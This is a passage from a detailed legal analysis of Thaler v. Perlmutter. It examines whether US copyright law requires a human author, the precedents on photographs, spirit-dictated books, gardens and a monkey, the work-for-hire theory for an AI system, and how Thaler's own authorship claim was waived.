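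Only ten years after the Act, a congressional agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, named a program as a possible author, which is awkward for the court. But the agency did not conclude that the program was an author. It was criticizing the commission's description of computers, and in this passage it did not dispute that the Copyright Office had required a human author before 1976. Its criticism mainly undermines the "double force" that Judge Millett found in the commission's agreement with the Office's practice.

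### Silence and deference

In his reply brief to the Supreme Court, Abbott argued that none of this amounted to a decision by Congress. He quoted *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, in which the Court refused to read old case law into the 1976 Act's word "employee" because, ordinarily, "Congress' silence is just that—silence". He added that Thaler's case was the first in which the Copyright Office published a refusal of an AI-generated work under its policy. Congress therefore had no such ruling to approve or reject in 1976.

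The government could answer that Congress was not simply silent, since it chose to use "author" again in a new statute. That answer is only partly satisfactory, because *Reid* also concerned what the 1976 Act had carried over from earlier law. But the Court in *Reid* also relied on the Act's text and structure, which pointed the other way. Abbott made the same claim about machine authorship, while the panel found that the text favoured human authors. His argument from silence therefore depends on his reading of the text.

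Abbott's other objection was that the court had revived judicial deference to agencies. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently, but *Loper Bright* ended that practice in 2024. Abbott argued that if judges no longer defer to agencies, they should not presume that Congress "silently deferred" to agencies either.

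Deferring to the Copyright Office is different from using its past practice as evidence of what Congress meant in 1976. If the Office rewrote its Compendium next year to accept machines as authors, a judge who deferred to the agency would have to consider following the new interpretation, while a judge who wanted to know what Congress meant would ignore it, because nothing the Office writes now can change what "author" meant then. The old reports and manuals can still serve as historical evidence, much like a dictionary of the period, and a judge is free to find them unpersuasive. *Loper Bright* allows for this use. The Supreme Court said that an agency's interpretation can be especially useful if it dates from around the time of the statute and has stayed consistent since. Judge Millett cited the decision for the panel's duty of independent judgment and turned to the Office's practice only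 after interpreting the text.

Abbott's worry would be justified if judges drew the inference from very little evidence, because an agency's past practice would then have almost as much influence as its opinions had under *Chevron*. The requirement of a well-settled meaning is supposed to prevent that, but the panel applied it generously. The Office had been consistent since at least 1965, and Abbott's reply brief cites no official statement from before 1976 that a machine could be an author. But the Office's papers from those years mention only a few computer-made works, and neither Congress nor any court had needed to decide how to treat one. That history can confirm a reading that the text already favours, but on its own it would be a weak basis for the ruling.

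## Earlier claims: a photograph, spirit messages, a garden and a monkey

Before Thaler applied, several people had gone to court over works that came partly or wholly from something other than a human. Judge Millett cited three of these cases to confirm her reading of the Act. She wrote that the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, had "squarely held" in a case about a garden that authors must be human, and that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had "strongly implied" the same in cases about a religious book and a monkey. She also suggested that Congress had accepted these rulings by leaving the law unchanged. Judge Howell, in the trial court, had given more weight to a much older Supreme Court case about a photograph.

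The weight of these precedents depends on what each court had to decide. A holding is a ruling the court needed to reach its result, and it binds lower courts and later panels in the same circuit. A dictum is a remark the court did not need, and it binds nobody. The D.C. Circuit did not have to follow the other two circuits, but a holding would still be better evidence, because judges usually examine a rule more carefully when the outcome depends on it.

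### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

The photographer Napoleon Sarony sued a lithographic company for copying his studio portrait of Oscar Wilde. The company argued that Congress could not extend copyright to photographs, because the Constitution allows it only for the "Writings" of "Authors" and a camera merely reproduces what is in front of it. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court ruled for Sarony, holding that Congress may protect photographs "so far as they are representatives of original intellectual conceptions of the author". Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted. The justices contrasted this work with the "merely mechanical" use of a device.

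Judge Howell used *Sarony* as her main example of a "consistent understanding" that copyright depends on human creativity in her ruling, which Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan reprinted with the petition. She wrote that human involvement and "ultimate creative control" were key to the result in that case, and that the Supreme Court had consistently recognised the human-authorship requirement.

That goes somewhat further than the decision. Nobody had proposed the camera as the author of the portrait. The justices had to choose between Sarony and no author at all, so they never considered Thaler's question of whether something other than a person could qualify, although they clearly assumed a human mind when they described authorship in terms of conceptions and intellectual invention.

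Judge Millett mentioned *Sarony* only in passing, once because the Copyright Office had cited it in its first refusal letter and once as an example of copyright law adapting to a new technology. She relied instead on the text of the 1976 Act. This was more cautious, because *Sarony* interprets the word "Authors" in the Constitution, and a ruling based on it would have come close to deciding whether the Constitution requires a human author.

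### The book from celestial beings

The Urantia Book is a religious text of more than 2,000 pages. Its followers believe that celestial beings delivered it through a patient of Dr. William Sadler, a Chicago psychiatrist. Sadler and a small group of followers, the Contact Commission, asked these beings questions and collected the answers. They then created the Urantia Foundation, which published the book in 1955 and registered the copyright. In 1990 Kristen Maaherra, a devoted reader, began giving away the full text on computer disks, and the Foundation sued her.

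Both sides believed that the celestial beings were the real authors. Maaherra argued that the book therefore lacked human creativity and could not be copyrighted. Judge Schroeder (1997), in *Urantia Foundation v. Kristen Maaherra*, ruled against her for the Ninth Circuit. The members of the Contact Commission had chosen and worded the questions, which influenced the arrangement of the answers and the order of the papers. This made the book a compilation, a work that is original because of how someone selected and arranged its contents. The copyright belonged first to those human compilers, who passed it to the Foundation along with the printing plates. Schroeder compared a single revelation, on its own, to a fact, which anyone may copy.

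"Strongly implied" is a fair description of this opinion, although Judge Millett quoted its weakest phrase. Schroeder wrote that an infringer must have copied something created by another "worldly entity", a term that also covers monkeys and computers. The sentence before it is better evidence, because there she wrote that "some element of human creativity must have occurred" for the book to qualify for copyright. But in the same paragraph she noted that the copyright laws "do not expressly require 'human' authorship" and that computer-generated works had caused considerable controversy. She also found human creativity in the book, so she could have reached the same result without deciding whether the law required it.

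The U.S. Department of Justice described the case less accurately in its Supreme Court brief, which listed *Urantia* among decisions in which appeals courts had "rejected efforts to obtain copyright in works allegedly authored by nonhumans". The Foundation was trying to enforce a copyright in such a work, and it won.

Urantia Foundation's *Foundation Wins Copyright Appeal* announced that the copyright would remain in force until 2030, but the foundation lost a later case. The jury in that case heard different evidence about how the book was produced, and the Tenth Circuit upheld its verdict in *Michael Foundation, Inc. v. Urantia Foundation* (2003). According to this evidence, the patient had written all 196 papers by hand, and Sadler's group had corrected only spelling and capital letters, without changing the order. Under the rules for older works, the right to renew the copyright in 1983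 therefore belonged to the patient's heirs. They had not renewed it, so the book was in the public domain.

The Tenth Circuit's order is not binding precedent, and both sides accepted that the patient had composed the text. Still, in each case the judges treated a person as the source of the copyright, regardless of where the believers thought the words came from. Thaler's application credited the machine with the whole work, so the D.C. Circuit had no person to treat as the source.

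### The wildflower garden

Chapman Kelley, a painter known for flowers and landscapes set within ellipses, planted *Wildflower Works* in Chicago's Grant Park in 1984. Its two oval beds covered 1.5 acres. Kelley selected between 48 and 60 species and arranged them to bloom in sequence, with brighter flowers toward the center of each oval. In 2004 the Chicago Park District cut the garden to less than half its size and turned the ovals into rectangles. Kelley sued under the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, which lets artists object to damaging changes to some kinds of art, but only if the work qualifies for copyright.

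The trial judge had found the garden insufficiently original. In *Chapman Kelley v. Chicago Park District*, Judge Sykes (2011) disagreed, since nobody claimed that Kelley had copied it and it showed more than a little creativity. Kelley lost on other grounds, which Picker (2011), a law professor at the University of Chicago, summarized as "didn't author and didn't fix". The court reasoned that a garden changes too much to count as fixed, and that most of what a visitor sees in it, such as the colors and shapes of the plants, "originates in nature, not in the mind of the gardener".

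Judge Millett's quotation, "[a]uthors of copyrightable works must be human", comes from Sykes's discussion of authorship. The result did not depend on that sentence. Kelley was human, and nobody had named the flowers as authors. Sykes decided that planting and tending a garden is not the kind of contribution that makes a person its author. The quoted sentence helps explain why nature's share did not count as authorship. But even if nonhumans could be authors, nature's share would not have been Kelley's, and he would have lost on fixation in any case.

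So "squarely held" overstates what the Seventh Circuit decided. The court held that this garden did not have the right kind of authorship, which is narrower than a rule about who can be an author. That can still be a holding even though the court also relied on fixation, since a court that gives two reasons for a result can be making two holdings. JIPLP's *Rare US moral rights ruling by Seventh Circuit* (2011) identifies authorship and fixation together as the "more fundamental problem" with Kelley's claim. Scholars disagree about the fixation ground, too. *Shape shifters*, an article on living art, argues that the court distorted the definition of fixation and that the result is better explained by an unstated assumption that gardens cannot be copyright "works". On that reading, the case has even less to do with who can be an author.

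*Kelley* is also less independent of the Copyright Office than it appears. Sykes took her sentence from a treatise by William Patry and supported it with the Office's 1984 Compendium. Judge Millett cites the case alongside the Office's long-standing rule, but the two agree partly because *Kelley* relied on the Office.

### The monkey's right to sue

In 2011 the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, where Naruto, a seven-year-old crested macaque, allegedly took several pictures of himself. Slater published them in a book that named him and his company as the copyright owners, although one caption described the macaque as "pressing the shutter button". People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued him in Naruto's name in 2015. According to the ABA Journal's *Monkey has no standing to assert copyright infringement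 in selfie case*, Slater settled by agreeing to give 25 percent of future gross revenue from the photo to charities that protect Indonesia's monkeys, but the Ninth Circuit still ruled on the case.

In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), Judge Bea asked whether a monkey may sue for copyright infringement. He relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit case that a lawyer had brought in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. Under that precedent, animals can sue only if a statute plainly authorizes it, and the Copyright Act doesn't. Bea added that words such as "widow" and "grandchildren" in the Act "imply humanity". Another judge, N.R. Smith, thought the court had no jurisdiction and should not have reached the Copyright Act.

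Judge Millett wrote that the Ninth Circuit had decided that an author "cannot be an animal", but it had decided only that an animal cannot sue. Being unable to sue doesn't rule out being an author. A human author who has not applied to register a US work generally can't sue for infringement either, but still owns the copyright. Bea did not rule on whether Naruto was the author of the pictures, or on who owned them if he wasn't. His remark about widows and grandchildren does suggest that authors are human, so "strongly implied" is defensible if it refers to that passage. Judge Howell had been more careful, acknowledging that the Ninth Circuit resolved the case "on standing grounds", which means on the right to sue.

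Only the macaque's case was brought on behalf of a nonhuman. Kelley sued on his own behalf, and the Urantia Foundation was defending a copyright it said it owned. Loose descriptions of these cases are common. Emory Law, for example, calls all three challenges "brought on behalf of wildflowers, crested macaques, and a new age deity".

### What Congress left alone

Judge Millett also used the three cases in an argument from Congress's inaction. Congress had not amended the Act since 1976 to allow AI authorship, and she wrote that this "might well be taken to be an acquiescence" in how courts had interpreted the Act. She was quoting *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.* (1908), a Supreme Court case about piano rolls. The idea is that legislators who know how judges read a statute and leave it unchanged probably accept that reading.

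The argument from Congress's silence works best when the courts have given a clear answer that Congress would want to correct if it disagreed. The earliest of the three rulings came 21 years after the Act, and none of them concerned a computer. The courts upheld a copyright in a book, denied copyright in a garden and held that a monkey could not sue. A member of Congress who favoured copyright for machine-made works would have had little reason to object to any of these rulings, and could have read in *Urantia* that the status of such works was still controversial. *White-Smith* is itself a reason not to read much into silence, because Congress changed the law on piano rolls the year after that ruling.

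Judge Millett also mentioned that a House task force had reported on AI and intellectual property in December 2024, which suggests that Congress was still considering the subject rather than satisfied with an old answer. But her result doesn't depend on the argument from Congress's inaction, because she had already interpreted the text and used that argument only to answer Thaler's complaint about the rule's effects.

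Judge Howell made the more modest and more defensible point that Thaler had not cited any decision granting copyright in a work made by a nonhuman. Abbott answered in the petition that courts accept corporations as authors, but those cases rest on the Act's special rule for employers.

### Lucky photographs

Abbott, by contrast, argued in the petition that courts protect photographs that depend heavily on luck, without asking how much control the photographer had, and that the Copyright Office cannot demand more from people who use AI. He argued that if Thaler took photographs at random throughout the day, "without any rhyme or reason", Thaler would be their author, and he saw no principled reason to treat the output of Thaler's machine differently.

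Abbott cited *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co.* (2005), in which a federal judge in New York recognised "originality in timing", which a photographer can achieve by "being at the right place at the right time". In *Cruz v. Cox Media Group* (2020), another judge protected an amateur's picture of a terror suspect's arrest. Abbott also relied on *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), in which, by his account, the First Circuit did not treat luck as a reason to deny a photograph protection. For accidents more generally, he cited *Alfred Bell*, which gave the example of a copyist startled by thunder, and *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales Corp.* (1945), where the court remarked that color blindness might make a man "a master of black and white art".

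The government's lawyers replied that nobody in the photography cases had tried to register a work with the camera as its sole author. They added that in *Harney* nobody disputed that the photographer had produced an original, expressive work, so the First Circuit did not have to decide whether luck can replace creativity. The judge in *Cruz* also found enough creativity in the amateur's picture.

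This is enough to answer the claim Thaler actually made. The cases establish that an author need not plan or foresee every detail of a work, but each of them starts with a human author. In *Alfred Bell*, that author is the copyist. Copyright can cover an author's accidents without making their cause, such as a clap of thunder, an author.

But that answer depends on what Thaler wrote on his form. It does not explain why a person who presses a shutter at a lucky moment has done enough, while a person who starts an image-making program and names himself as the author may not have. One possible explanation is that even a careless photographer picks a place, a direction and a moment, and so has some say in what the picture shows. In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2000), the Ninth Circuit quoted a similar view from a treatise, that almost any photograph qualifies for copyright because of the photographer's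 choice of subject, angle, lighting and timing. But this explanation does not fit Abbott's random snapshots well, and someone who runs a program also chooses when to run it.

*Kelley* makes the line harder to draw. Kelley chose dozens of plant species and planned where and when their colors would appear, but the Seventh Circuit held that this was not authorship because the rest of the garden's appearance came from nature. But someone who photographed the garden in bloom would probably have owned a copyright in the picture.

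## The machine as employee: the work-made-for-hire theory

American courts have long recognised corporations as authors, though they have not recognised a spirit, a garden or a monkey. Corporations qualify under the Copyright Act's rule on works made for hire, which treats an employer as the author of what an employee creates. Thaler argued from this rule that authors need not be human, since corporations can be authors. He also argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, which would make him the author of its picture. A court could accept one argument and reject the other, because whether corporations can be authors does not depend on whether a machine can be an employee.

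### How an employer becomes the author

Suppose a publisher's staff illustrator draws a book cover as part of the job. The illustrator would ordinarily be the author, but § 101 defines a work made for hire as one that an employee prepares "within the scope of his or her employment". Under § 201(b), the employer "is considered the author" of such a work and, unless the two have agreed otherwise in writing, owns the rights. The illustrator never had the copyright, so the publisher doesn't have to buy it. A comic strip that the illustrator draws at home for fun would normally be outside the job, so it would belong to the illustrator.

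Under a separate rule in Section 101, a freelancer's commissioned work is made for hire only if the parties say so in a document they both sign and the work belongs to one of nine categories: contributions to collective works (such as magazines), parts of films and other audiovisual works, translations, supplementary works, compilations, instructional texts, tests, answer material for tests, and atlases. A painting that a publisher commissions for its lobby fits none of these, so the painter is the author whatever the contract calls the arrangement. The publisher can still buy the copyright, but that doesn't make it the author.

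The Act does not define "employee". The leading decision on its meaning is the Supreme Court's *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). In 1985 the Community, which campaigned against homelessness, wanted a sculpture for a Christmas pageant in Washington. The sculpture would show a modern Nativity, with a homeless family huddled on a steam grate. The sculptor James Earl Reid agreed to make the figures for no more than $15,000 in costs and donated his labor, while the Community built the grate and the base. Nobody signed an agreement or mentioned copyright. Members visited the studio and influenced the design. For example, they rejected suitcases for the family's belongings and insisted on a shopping cart. The two sides later disagreed about taking the sculpture on tour, and each registered the copyright.

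The organisation argued that it was the employer because it had controlled how the sculpture turned out. The trial judge agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument. Justice Marshall reasoned that anyone who commissions a work can specify what it should be like. If that were enough for employment, many commissions would count as employees' work, and Congress would have had little reason to list nine categories or require a signed agreement. He held that "employee" has its usual meaning under the common law of agency, the judge-made rules about when one person acts for another. Those rules require a court to look at the whole relationship, and nearly everything about this one indicated that the sculptor was an independent contractor.

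### Corporations and the word "considered"

Abbott wrote in the petition that corporations and other nonhuman "persons" had been authors "without controversy for over a century". He was right that corporate authorship is ordinary. A Copyright Office study cited in *Reid* found that works made for hire accounted for about 40 percent of registrations as of 1955. But the cases Abbott cited also involved human creators. In one of them, *Marvel Characters, Inc. v. Kirby* (2013), the comic-book artist Jack Kirby drew the works that belonged to the company.

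Judge Millett agreed that the law can recognise corporations and governments as authors, but her opinion, available on Justia, relies on the word "considered" in § 201(b). If Congress had thought of employers as authors in the ordinary sense, she reasoned, it would have written that they "are the author". On her reading, a human being creates the work, and the authorship and its protections "transfer instantaneously, as a matter of law", to whoever hired that person. The publisher in the example is therefore an author only because the illustrator drew something.

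The distinction makes sense, but it is easy to overstate. An adoption law might provide that an adopted child "is considered" the child of the adoptive parents. That gives the child the full legal status of a son or daughter, but the provision is necessary because the word "child" might not otherwise include adopted children. Similarly, a publisher is the author for every purpose of the Copyright Act, since § 201(b) applies "for purposes of this title", but only because of a special rule.

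"Transfer" is a less apt word. Judge Millett cited *Reid* for it, but the page she cited describes an exception to the general rule that the creator is the author, and explains that work-for-hire status determines who first owns the copyright. No right ever passes from the illustrator to the publisher. The panel's argument works without a transfer, because it requires only that a human made the work that the law then credits to someone else.

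Judge Millett did not mention the earlier wording that "considered" replaced. Under the 1909 copyright statute, which *Reid* quotes, "the word 'author' shall include an employer" in the case of works made for hire. Before 1976, Congress had expressly defined some employers as authors, and many of those employers were companies. This complicates the panel's claim that "author" had a settled human meaning when Congress reused it. Congress may have switched to "considered" to make the distinction Judge Millett drew, but the history in *Reid* shows no sign of that. It describes years of negotiation between publishers and authors over which commissioned works should count as made for hire, and it records no dispute over whether an employer was really an author.

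Still, the older wording doesn't help Thaler much. A legislature says that a word "shall include" something when people might otherwise think the word doesn't cover it. Under both statutes, employers became authors because Congress said so, and only for works that somebody had made for them.

*Reid* itself gave Abbott an example that was more awkward for the panel. The Supreme Court decided that the sculpture was not made for hire, but said that the organisation might still be a joint author of it. Joint authorship falls under the ordinary rule in § 201(a), so the word "considered" can't explain this part of the decision, which Judge Millett did not discuss. The justices probably treated the organisation as representing its members, the people who conceived the scene and built the base. They also left the question to the trial court and did not rule that an organisation can be an author without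 human contributors. But they were evidently comfortable using "author" for an organisation outside the work-for-hire rule.

### "Legal entities" and anonymous works

Judge Millett went further than she needed to when she wrote that Congress "was careful to avoid using the word 'author' by itself" for nonhuman entities. Abbott answered in his reply brief with two § 101 definitions that do not contain the word "considered".

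The stronger of them defines a "United States work", whose owner generally has to seek registration before suing. As Abbott quoted it, a published work can qualify if its authors are all "legal entities with headquarters in, the United States". The full sentence in the U.S. Code (1998) mentions legal entities only "in the case of an audiovisual work", a limit that Abbott replaced with an ellipsis. The clause also matters only when a work is first published in a foreign country that has no relevant copyright treaty. For other published works, the place of publication determines whether they qualify.

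Films are commonly works made for hire, with a production company as the author. The missing words suggest that when Congress wrote about the headquarters of a film's authors, it was probably applying § 201(b) and did not mean to create another class of nonhuman authors. This reading preserves the panel's result but not Judge Millett's generalisation, because the definition plainly uses "authors" for companies. It also doesn't help the Creativity Machine qualify as an author, since, as Abbott had conceded, the machine is not a legal entity.

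The phrase about audiovisual works is also weak evidence of what Congress meant by "authors" in 1976, because it shows how a later Congress used the word. The 1994 text of § 101 in the U.S. Code has the same phrase in an earlier definition, which concerned the "country of origin" of works under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The United States joined that treaty only in 1989. The panel's reliance on the 1980 amendment has the same weakness.

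Abbott's other example is the definition of an "anonymous work", which dates from the original Act. Crouch, a law professor who runs the patent blog Patently-O, called it a "curious definition" in *“Anonymous Work” and the AI Author Fight*. Crouch asked why Congress would define a category of works with no identified natural person if it assumed that every author was a natural person.

Under the U.S. Code, a work is anonymous if no natural person is identified as author "on the copies or phonorecords", meaning the physical objects that carry it, such as books and records. Abbott left out those quoted words too. With them, the definition depends only on how the copies are labeled. A novel with no name on its title page is anonymous even though a person wrote it, and the definition doesn't specify who or what the author of an anonymous work might be.

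Abbott suggested that if Congress had meant only people who hide their identity, it could have referred to a work for which "a natural person author provides no name or identification". It could have, but it also had a reason to choose the broader wording. A company brochure might name the company but none of the employees who wrote it. The brochure would then identify an author, because the company has that status under § 201(b), but not a human one. The words "natural person" make clear that the brochure is still anonymous. This explanation answers Crouch's puzzle without involving machines, but it does require Congress to have known that some authors are not natural persons.

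### Whether a machine can be an employee

Thaler's other argument would have made him the author directly. In the petition, Abbott wrote that the machine had acted as Thaler's employee, but "solely for purposes of" this doctrine. He included "solely" to prevent wider consequences, such as a machine claiming wages. He relied on *Horror Inc. v. Miller* (2021), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that "employee" can mean different things in copyright law and labor law. The same person can therefore be an employee under one statute and not under another. But the court still applied the test from *Reid*, which ties copyright law to the ordinary idea of employment.

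Abbott argued that Thaler passed that test easily because he had "total control over the AI itself", more than *Reid* required. This differs from the argument that failed in *Reid*, where the organisation relied on its control over the sculpture. Abbott was relying on control over the worker, which agency law does take into account. The comparison below uses circumstances that the Supreme Court considered, with the entries for the machine based on Thaler's ownership and use of it:

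| Circumstance | The sculptor in *Reid* | A staff illustrator | The Creativity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the tools | The sculptor | The publisher | Thaler, who also owns the supposed employee |
| Who decides when to work | The sculptor | The publisher | Thaler |
| Whether the hirer can assign more projects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who hires assistants | The sculptor | The publisher | Thaler, if anyone |
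| Payment | Instalments for one project | A salary | None |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | None | Both | None |

The machine resembles the staff illustrator more than the sculptor on the rows about control, but Thaler's printer would too. Courts use these circumstances to decide whether somebody who has agreed to do the work is an employee or an independent contractor, so they are a poor guide to whether a piece of equipment is a worker at all. The Supreme Court also tied the word "employee" to the "conventional relation" of employer and employee, and Abbott did not identify any case in which a court had found that relation between a person and a machine.

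Thaler's emphasis on control is also hard to reconcile with his statement to the Copyright Office that the machine created the picture autonomously. The more completely he controlled the machine, the more it looks like a tool, and someone who makes a picture with a tool can be the picture's author without treating the tool as an employee.

### Three grounds for rejecting the theory

The Review Board, Judge Howell and the D.C. Circuit all rejected the idea that the machine was Thaler's employee, but some of their main reasons rule out more than others.

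The Review Board's first argument was that a work made for hire always results from "a binding legal contract", either for employment or for a particular commission, and that the Creativity Machine cannot enter into one. Judge Howell made a similar point in a footnote to her ruling, where she wrote that the words "his or her employment" clearly referred to human employees, and that a commission requires a "meeting of the minds" and signatures, which a nonhuman entity can't provide. The U.S. Department of Justice likewise argued in the Supreme Court that a nonhuman creator cannot take a job or sign an agreement.

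This is the narrowest ground but also the most independent, because it would defeat the employee theory even if the Copyright Act allowed machines to be authors. On its own, however, it would leave Thaler free to argue that the Creativity Machine was an ordinary author under § 201(a). The employee theory might also become viable again if a legislature gave AI systems the legal capacity to make contracts.

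Supporters of this contract argument stated it too broadly. Agency law requires both sides to consent, but it can treat an unpaid volunteer as an employee without a binding contract. A party to a signed agreement need not be human either, since a translation company can sign a commission agreement through one of its officers. The Creativity Machine, however, has no legal personality, so it can neither consent to work for Thaler nor authorise anyone to sign for it.

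Judge Howell rejected the theory mainly because the picture had never had a copyright. She wrote that Thaler's theories about ownership "put the cart before the horse", because the provisions on works made for hire "presuppose that an interest exists to be claimed". The Review Board had also given this reason, noting that the doctrine identifies a work's owner and does not determine whether copyright protects the work. The Act's text supports them, because section 201 allocates the copyright "in a work protected under this title". A court therefore has to know that the Act protects a work before it asks who owns it.

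Unlike the argument about contracts, this one depends on the human-authorship requirement. Judge Howell could say that no copyright existed only because she had already decided that machine-made works do not qualify. Her reasoning alone would allow a machine to be an employee and its employer to own its work, if the work were eligible for copyright. If Congress extended copyright to such works, this objection would disappear, and Thaler could make his employment argument again.

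The D.C. Circuit gave the broadest reason for rejecting this theory. Under § 102(a), copyright protects only "original works of authorship". That condition applies to every work, including those made for hire, and Judge Millett held that "authorship", like "author", refers to a human being. Whoever makes a work for hire must therefore be human, so a new law letting AI systems sign employment contracts would not be enough to help Thaler. A company also cannot obtain a valid copyright in a purely machine-made picture by naming itself as the employer, even if the Copyright Office registers the claim by mistake.

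Under her reasoning, a company can still own the copyright in work its staff make with AI. If the publisher's illustrator makes a cover with an image generator and contributes enough to be an author, the cover can be a work made for hire in the usual way. If the illustrator contributes too little, there is no copyright for the publisher to own, however clear the employment contract is.

The weak point in this reasoning is the step from "author" to "authorship". If a corporation could be an author in the ordinary sense, works of authorship would not necessarily need a human creator. Judge Millett's reading of "considered" was meant to rule that out, and Abbott's examples show that Congress used the words less carefully than she claimed. But the panel could have relied on the structure of the work-for-hire rule instead. Under that rule, a company becomes the author of work that an employee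 or a commissioned creator has prepared, and the rule does not provide for a company, or anything else, to be the author of a work that nobody made.

### The professors' proposal

Some of Thaler's academic supporters wanted courts to extend the doctrine to AI systems generally. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues urged the Supreme Court to treat these systems "similarly to employees or contractors" because the systems have "autonomous, creative, and independent features". The 14 signatories were professors, researchers and attorneys. Their idea came from a 2017 article by the law professor Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid. Under their proposal, users or owners would receive the copyright and be accountable for the output, which would encourage them to avoid infringing others' rights. The signatories thought the model might also help with accountability for harm under criminal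 and tort law.

The proposal has advantages over treating a machine as an ordinary author. The legal author would be a person or company that can own property and sign documents. The Act's rules on duration and termination for works made for hire would apply, so a court would not have to invent a lifespan or heirs for a program.

It conflicts with *Reid*, though, as a reading of the present Act. AI systems are not employees in the conventional sense, and calling them contractors doesn't help, because a commissioned work must fit one of the nine categories and needs a signed agreement. A standalone picture like Thaler's usually fits none of the categories. During the drafting of the 1976 Act, an attempt to add portraits to the list failed after the Register of Copyrights objected that artists and photographers were among the "most vulnerable" people copyright protects.

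Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues seem to have overlooked this limit elsewhere in their brief. The Copyright Office had compared writing a prompt to commissioning an artist, and they replied that the work-for-hire doctrine would give the copyright to the person who commissioned the work. The organisation in *Reid* had commissioned a sculpture and lost on that point. The Supreme Court also described § 101 as a carefully negotiated compromise between publishers and authors, and said that judges should therefore follow its wording particularly closely. Expanding it to include software would be a substantial change for a court to make.

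Accountability is not a strong reason for granting copyright either. Someone who publishes an infringing picture can be liable whether or not they own any rights in it. A legislature could make users or owners responsible for what their AI systems produce without giving them a monopoly over it.

The proposal also leaves open whether the machine's user or its owner would be the employer. Thaler avoided the problem because he had programmed the Creativity Machine, owned it and used it himself. With a commercial image generator, a subscriber asks for the picture and a company owns and runs the system. The company has more lasting control over the supposed worker, so the analogy with employment seems to favour it, while the subscriber looks more like the company's client. According to *Reid*, Congress's main goal in revising the law was to make copyright ownership more predictable. The professors'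 proposal would not do that without a choice between users and owners.

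## Thaler as author: the claim the court said came too late

Thaler also claimed that he was the picture's author himself because he had built the Creativity Machine and used it to make the image. This claim is simpler than his employee theory because it does not require a court to treat software as a worker. It is also the only one of his claims that could satisfy the human-authorship requirement, since Thaler is human. No court decided the claim, because Judge Howell ruled that it relied on facts he had not given the Copyright Office, and the D.C. Circuit ruled that he had not properly challenged her decision.

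### What Thaler told the Copyright Office

The application form identifies Thaler only as the machine's owner. Nothing on its three pages indicates that he had programmed the machine, operated it or influenced the picture. His lawyers later described the form inaccurately. Abbott and Lamoureux (2024), in *Appellant's Opening Brief*, wrote that it listed him as the "creator of the Creativity Machine", and the petition from Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan cites it as the place where Thaler explained that he was the machine's "user and programmer". Neither phrase appears on the form.

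Thaler's two requests for reconsideration are in *Thaler Appendix to Appeal* (2024). Near the start of each, Abbott confirmed that the picture "lacks traditional human authorship" and that an AI had "autonomously generated" it. Three pages later, he suggested that the copyright should belong to the machine's owner, user or programmer, and noted that Thaler was all three. Abbott offered these facts as reasons for Thaler to own the copyright, while still asking the Office to recognise the machine as the author.

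In the same requests, Abbott argued against the claim Thaler would later make. He wrote that naming an AI as author would prevent people from receiving "undeserved acknowledgement", and that taking credit for an AI's work "would diminish the accomplishments" of people who create without one. He also warned that people who control an AI would claim its output as their own, and he called such claims inaccurate. Thaler controlled an AI, so by Abbott's 2019 reasoning he would have been wrong to name himself as the author of this picture.

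When the Registration Program replied that it had no evidence of sufficient human creative input, Thaler could have described any instructions he gave the machine, how he chose the material it learned from, or whether he picked this picture out of many. In the second request, Abbott repeated the sentence about the user and programmer without adding any such detail.

### How the claim changed in court

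In the June 2022 complaint, Thaler's lawyers argued that the machine behaved like an employee. They wrote that it "only operates at Dr. Thaler's direction" and had made the picture at his "insistence". But they also defined an AI-generated work as one to which no natural person had contributed "as a traditional author".

Thaler went further in his motion for summary judgment, asserting that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work", according to Judge Howell's ruling, which Brown, Neri, Smith & Khan reprint with the petition. Howell thought this implied "a controlling role" and contradicted what Thaler had told the Copyright Office.

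In the opening appeal brief, Abbott and Lamoureux argued as a last alternative that Thaler himself was the author. They acknowledged that he had not created the picture as a traditional author would. But he had built and used the machine, and the picture would not exist "but for" him, so they called him its "ultimate originator". That test is too broad, because a painting might not exist without the patron who paid for it, yet the painter is the author. They also called Thaler the work's producer because he "undertook to have the work created". This resembles the British rule on computer-generated works, which Parliament had to enact specially.

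A person who makes a picture with software would normally claim that the software was a tool and that they made the creative choices. Thaler's lawyers expressly declined to argue this. A page before claiming direct authorship, they wrote that it "has never been the argument" that Thaler directed the AI as one would use Photoshop. They also wrote that the AI had "performed the traditional elements of authorship". They therefore made the unusual claim to the D.C. Circuit that a person can be the author of a picture even though a machine did the creative work.

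### Why courts keep to the agency's record

Judge Howell had to review the refusal on the papers the Copyright Office had at the time. She quoted the D.C. Circuit's statement in *CTS Corp. v. EPA* (2014) that a court should have "neither more nor less information than did the agency".

The rule exists because agencies examine applications and determine the facts, while courts check their decisions for legal error. Suppose a man applies for a disability pension and mentions only a bad back, then reveals a heart condition after the agency turns him down. He may deserve the pension, but the officials made no mistake given the information they had. If applicants could add facts in court, judges would have to investigate claims that no official had examined, and applicants would have less reason to give the agency a full account. The rule also restricts the agency, so the government could not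 have defended the refusal in court by arguing for the first time that the picture was too simple to be original.

This rule excludes new facts, but not necessarily a new argument based on facts already in the record. Thaler might have argued that being the machine's "user and programmer" was enough to make him the author. Under a separate rule, called waiver or forfeiture, a party loses an argument by giving it up or failing to raise it at the proper stage.

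Howell's ruling mainly concerned Thaler's effort "to update and modify the facts", which she wrote was "too late". She did not use the word "waiver", but Judge Millett's opinion describes the ruling more broadly, as a finding that Thaler had waived the argument itself.

### Two failures at different stages

Judge Millett gave two reasons for not deciding whether Thaler was the author. In the introduction to her opinion, she wrote that his argument "was waived before the agency", which refers to what he failed to tell the Copyright Office between 2018 and 2020.

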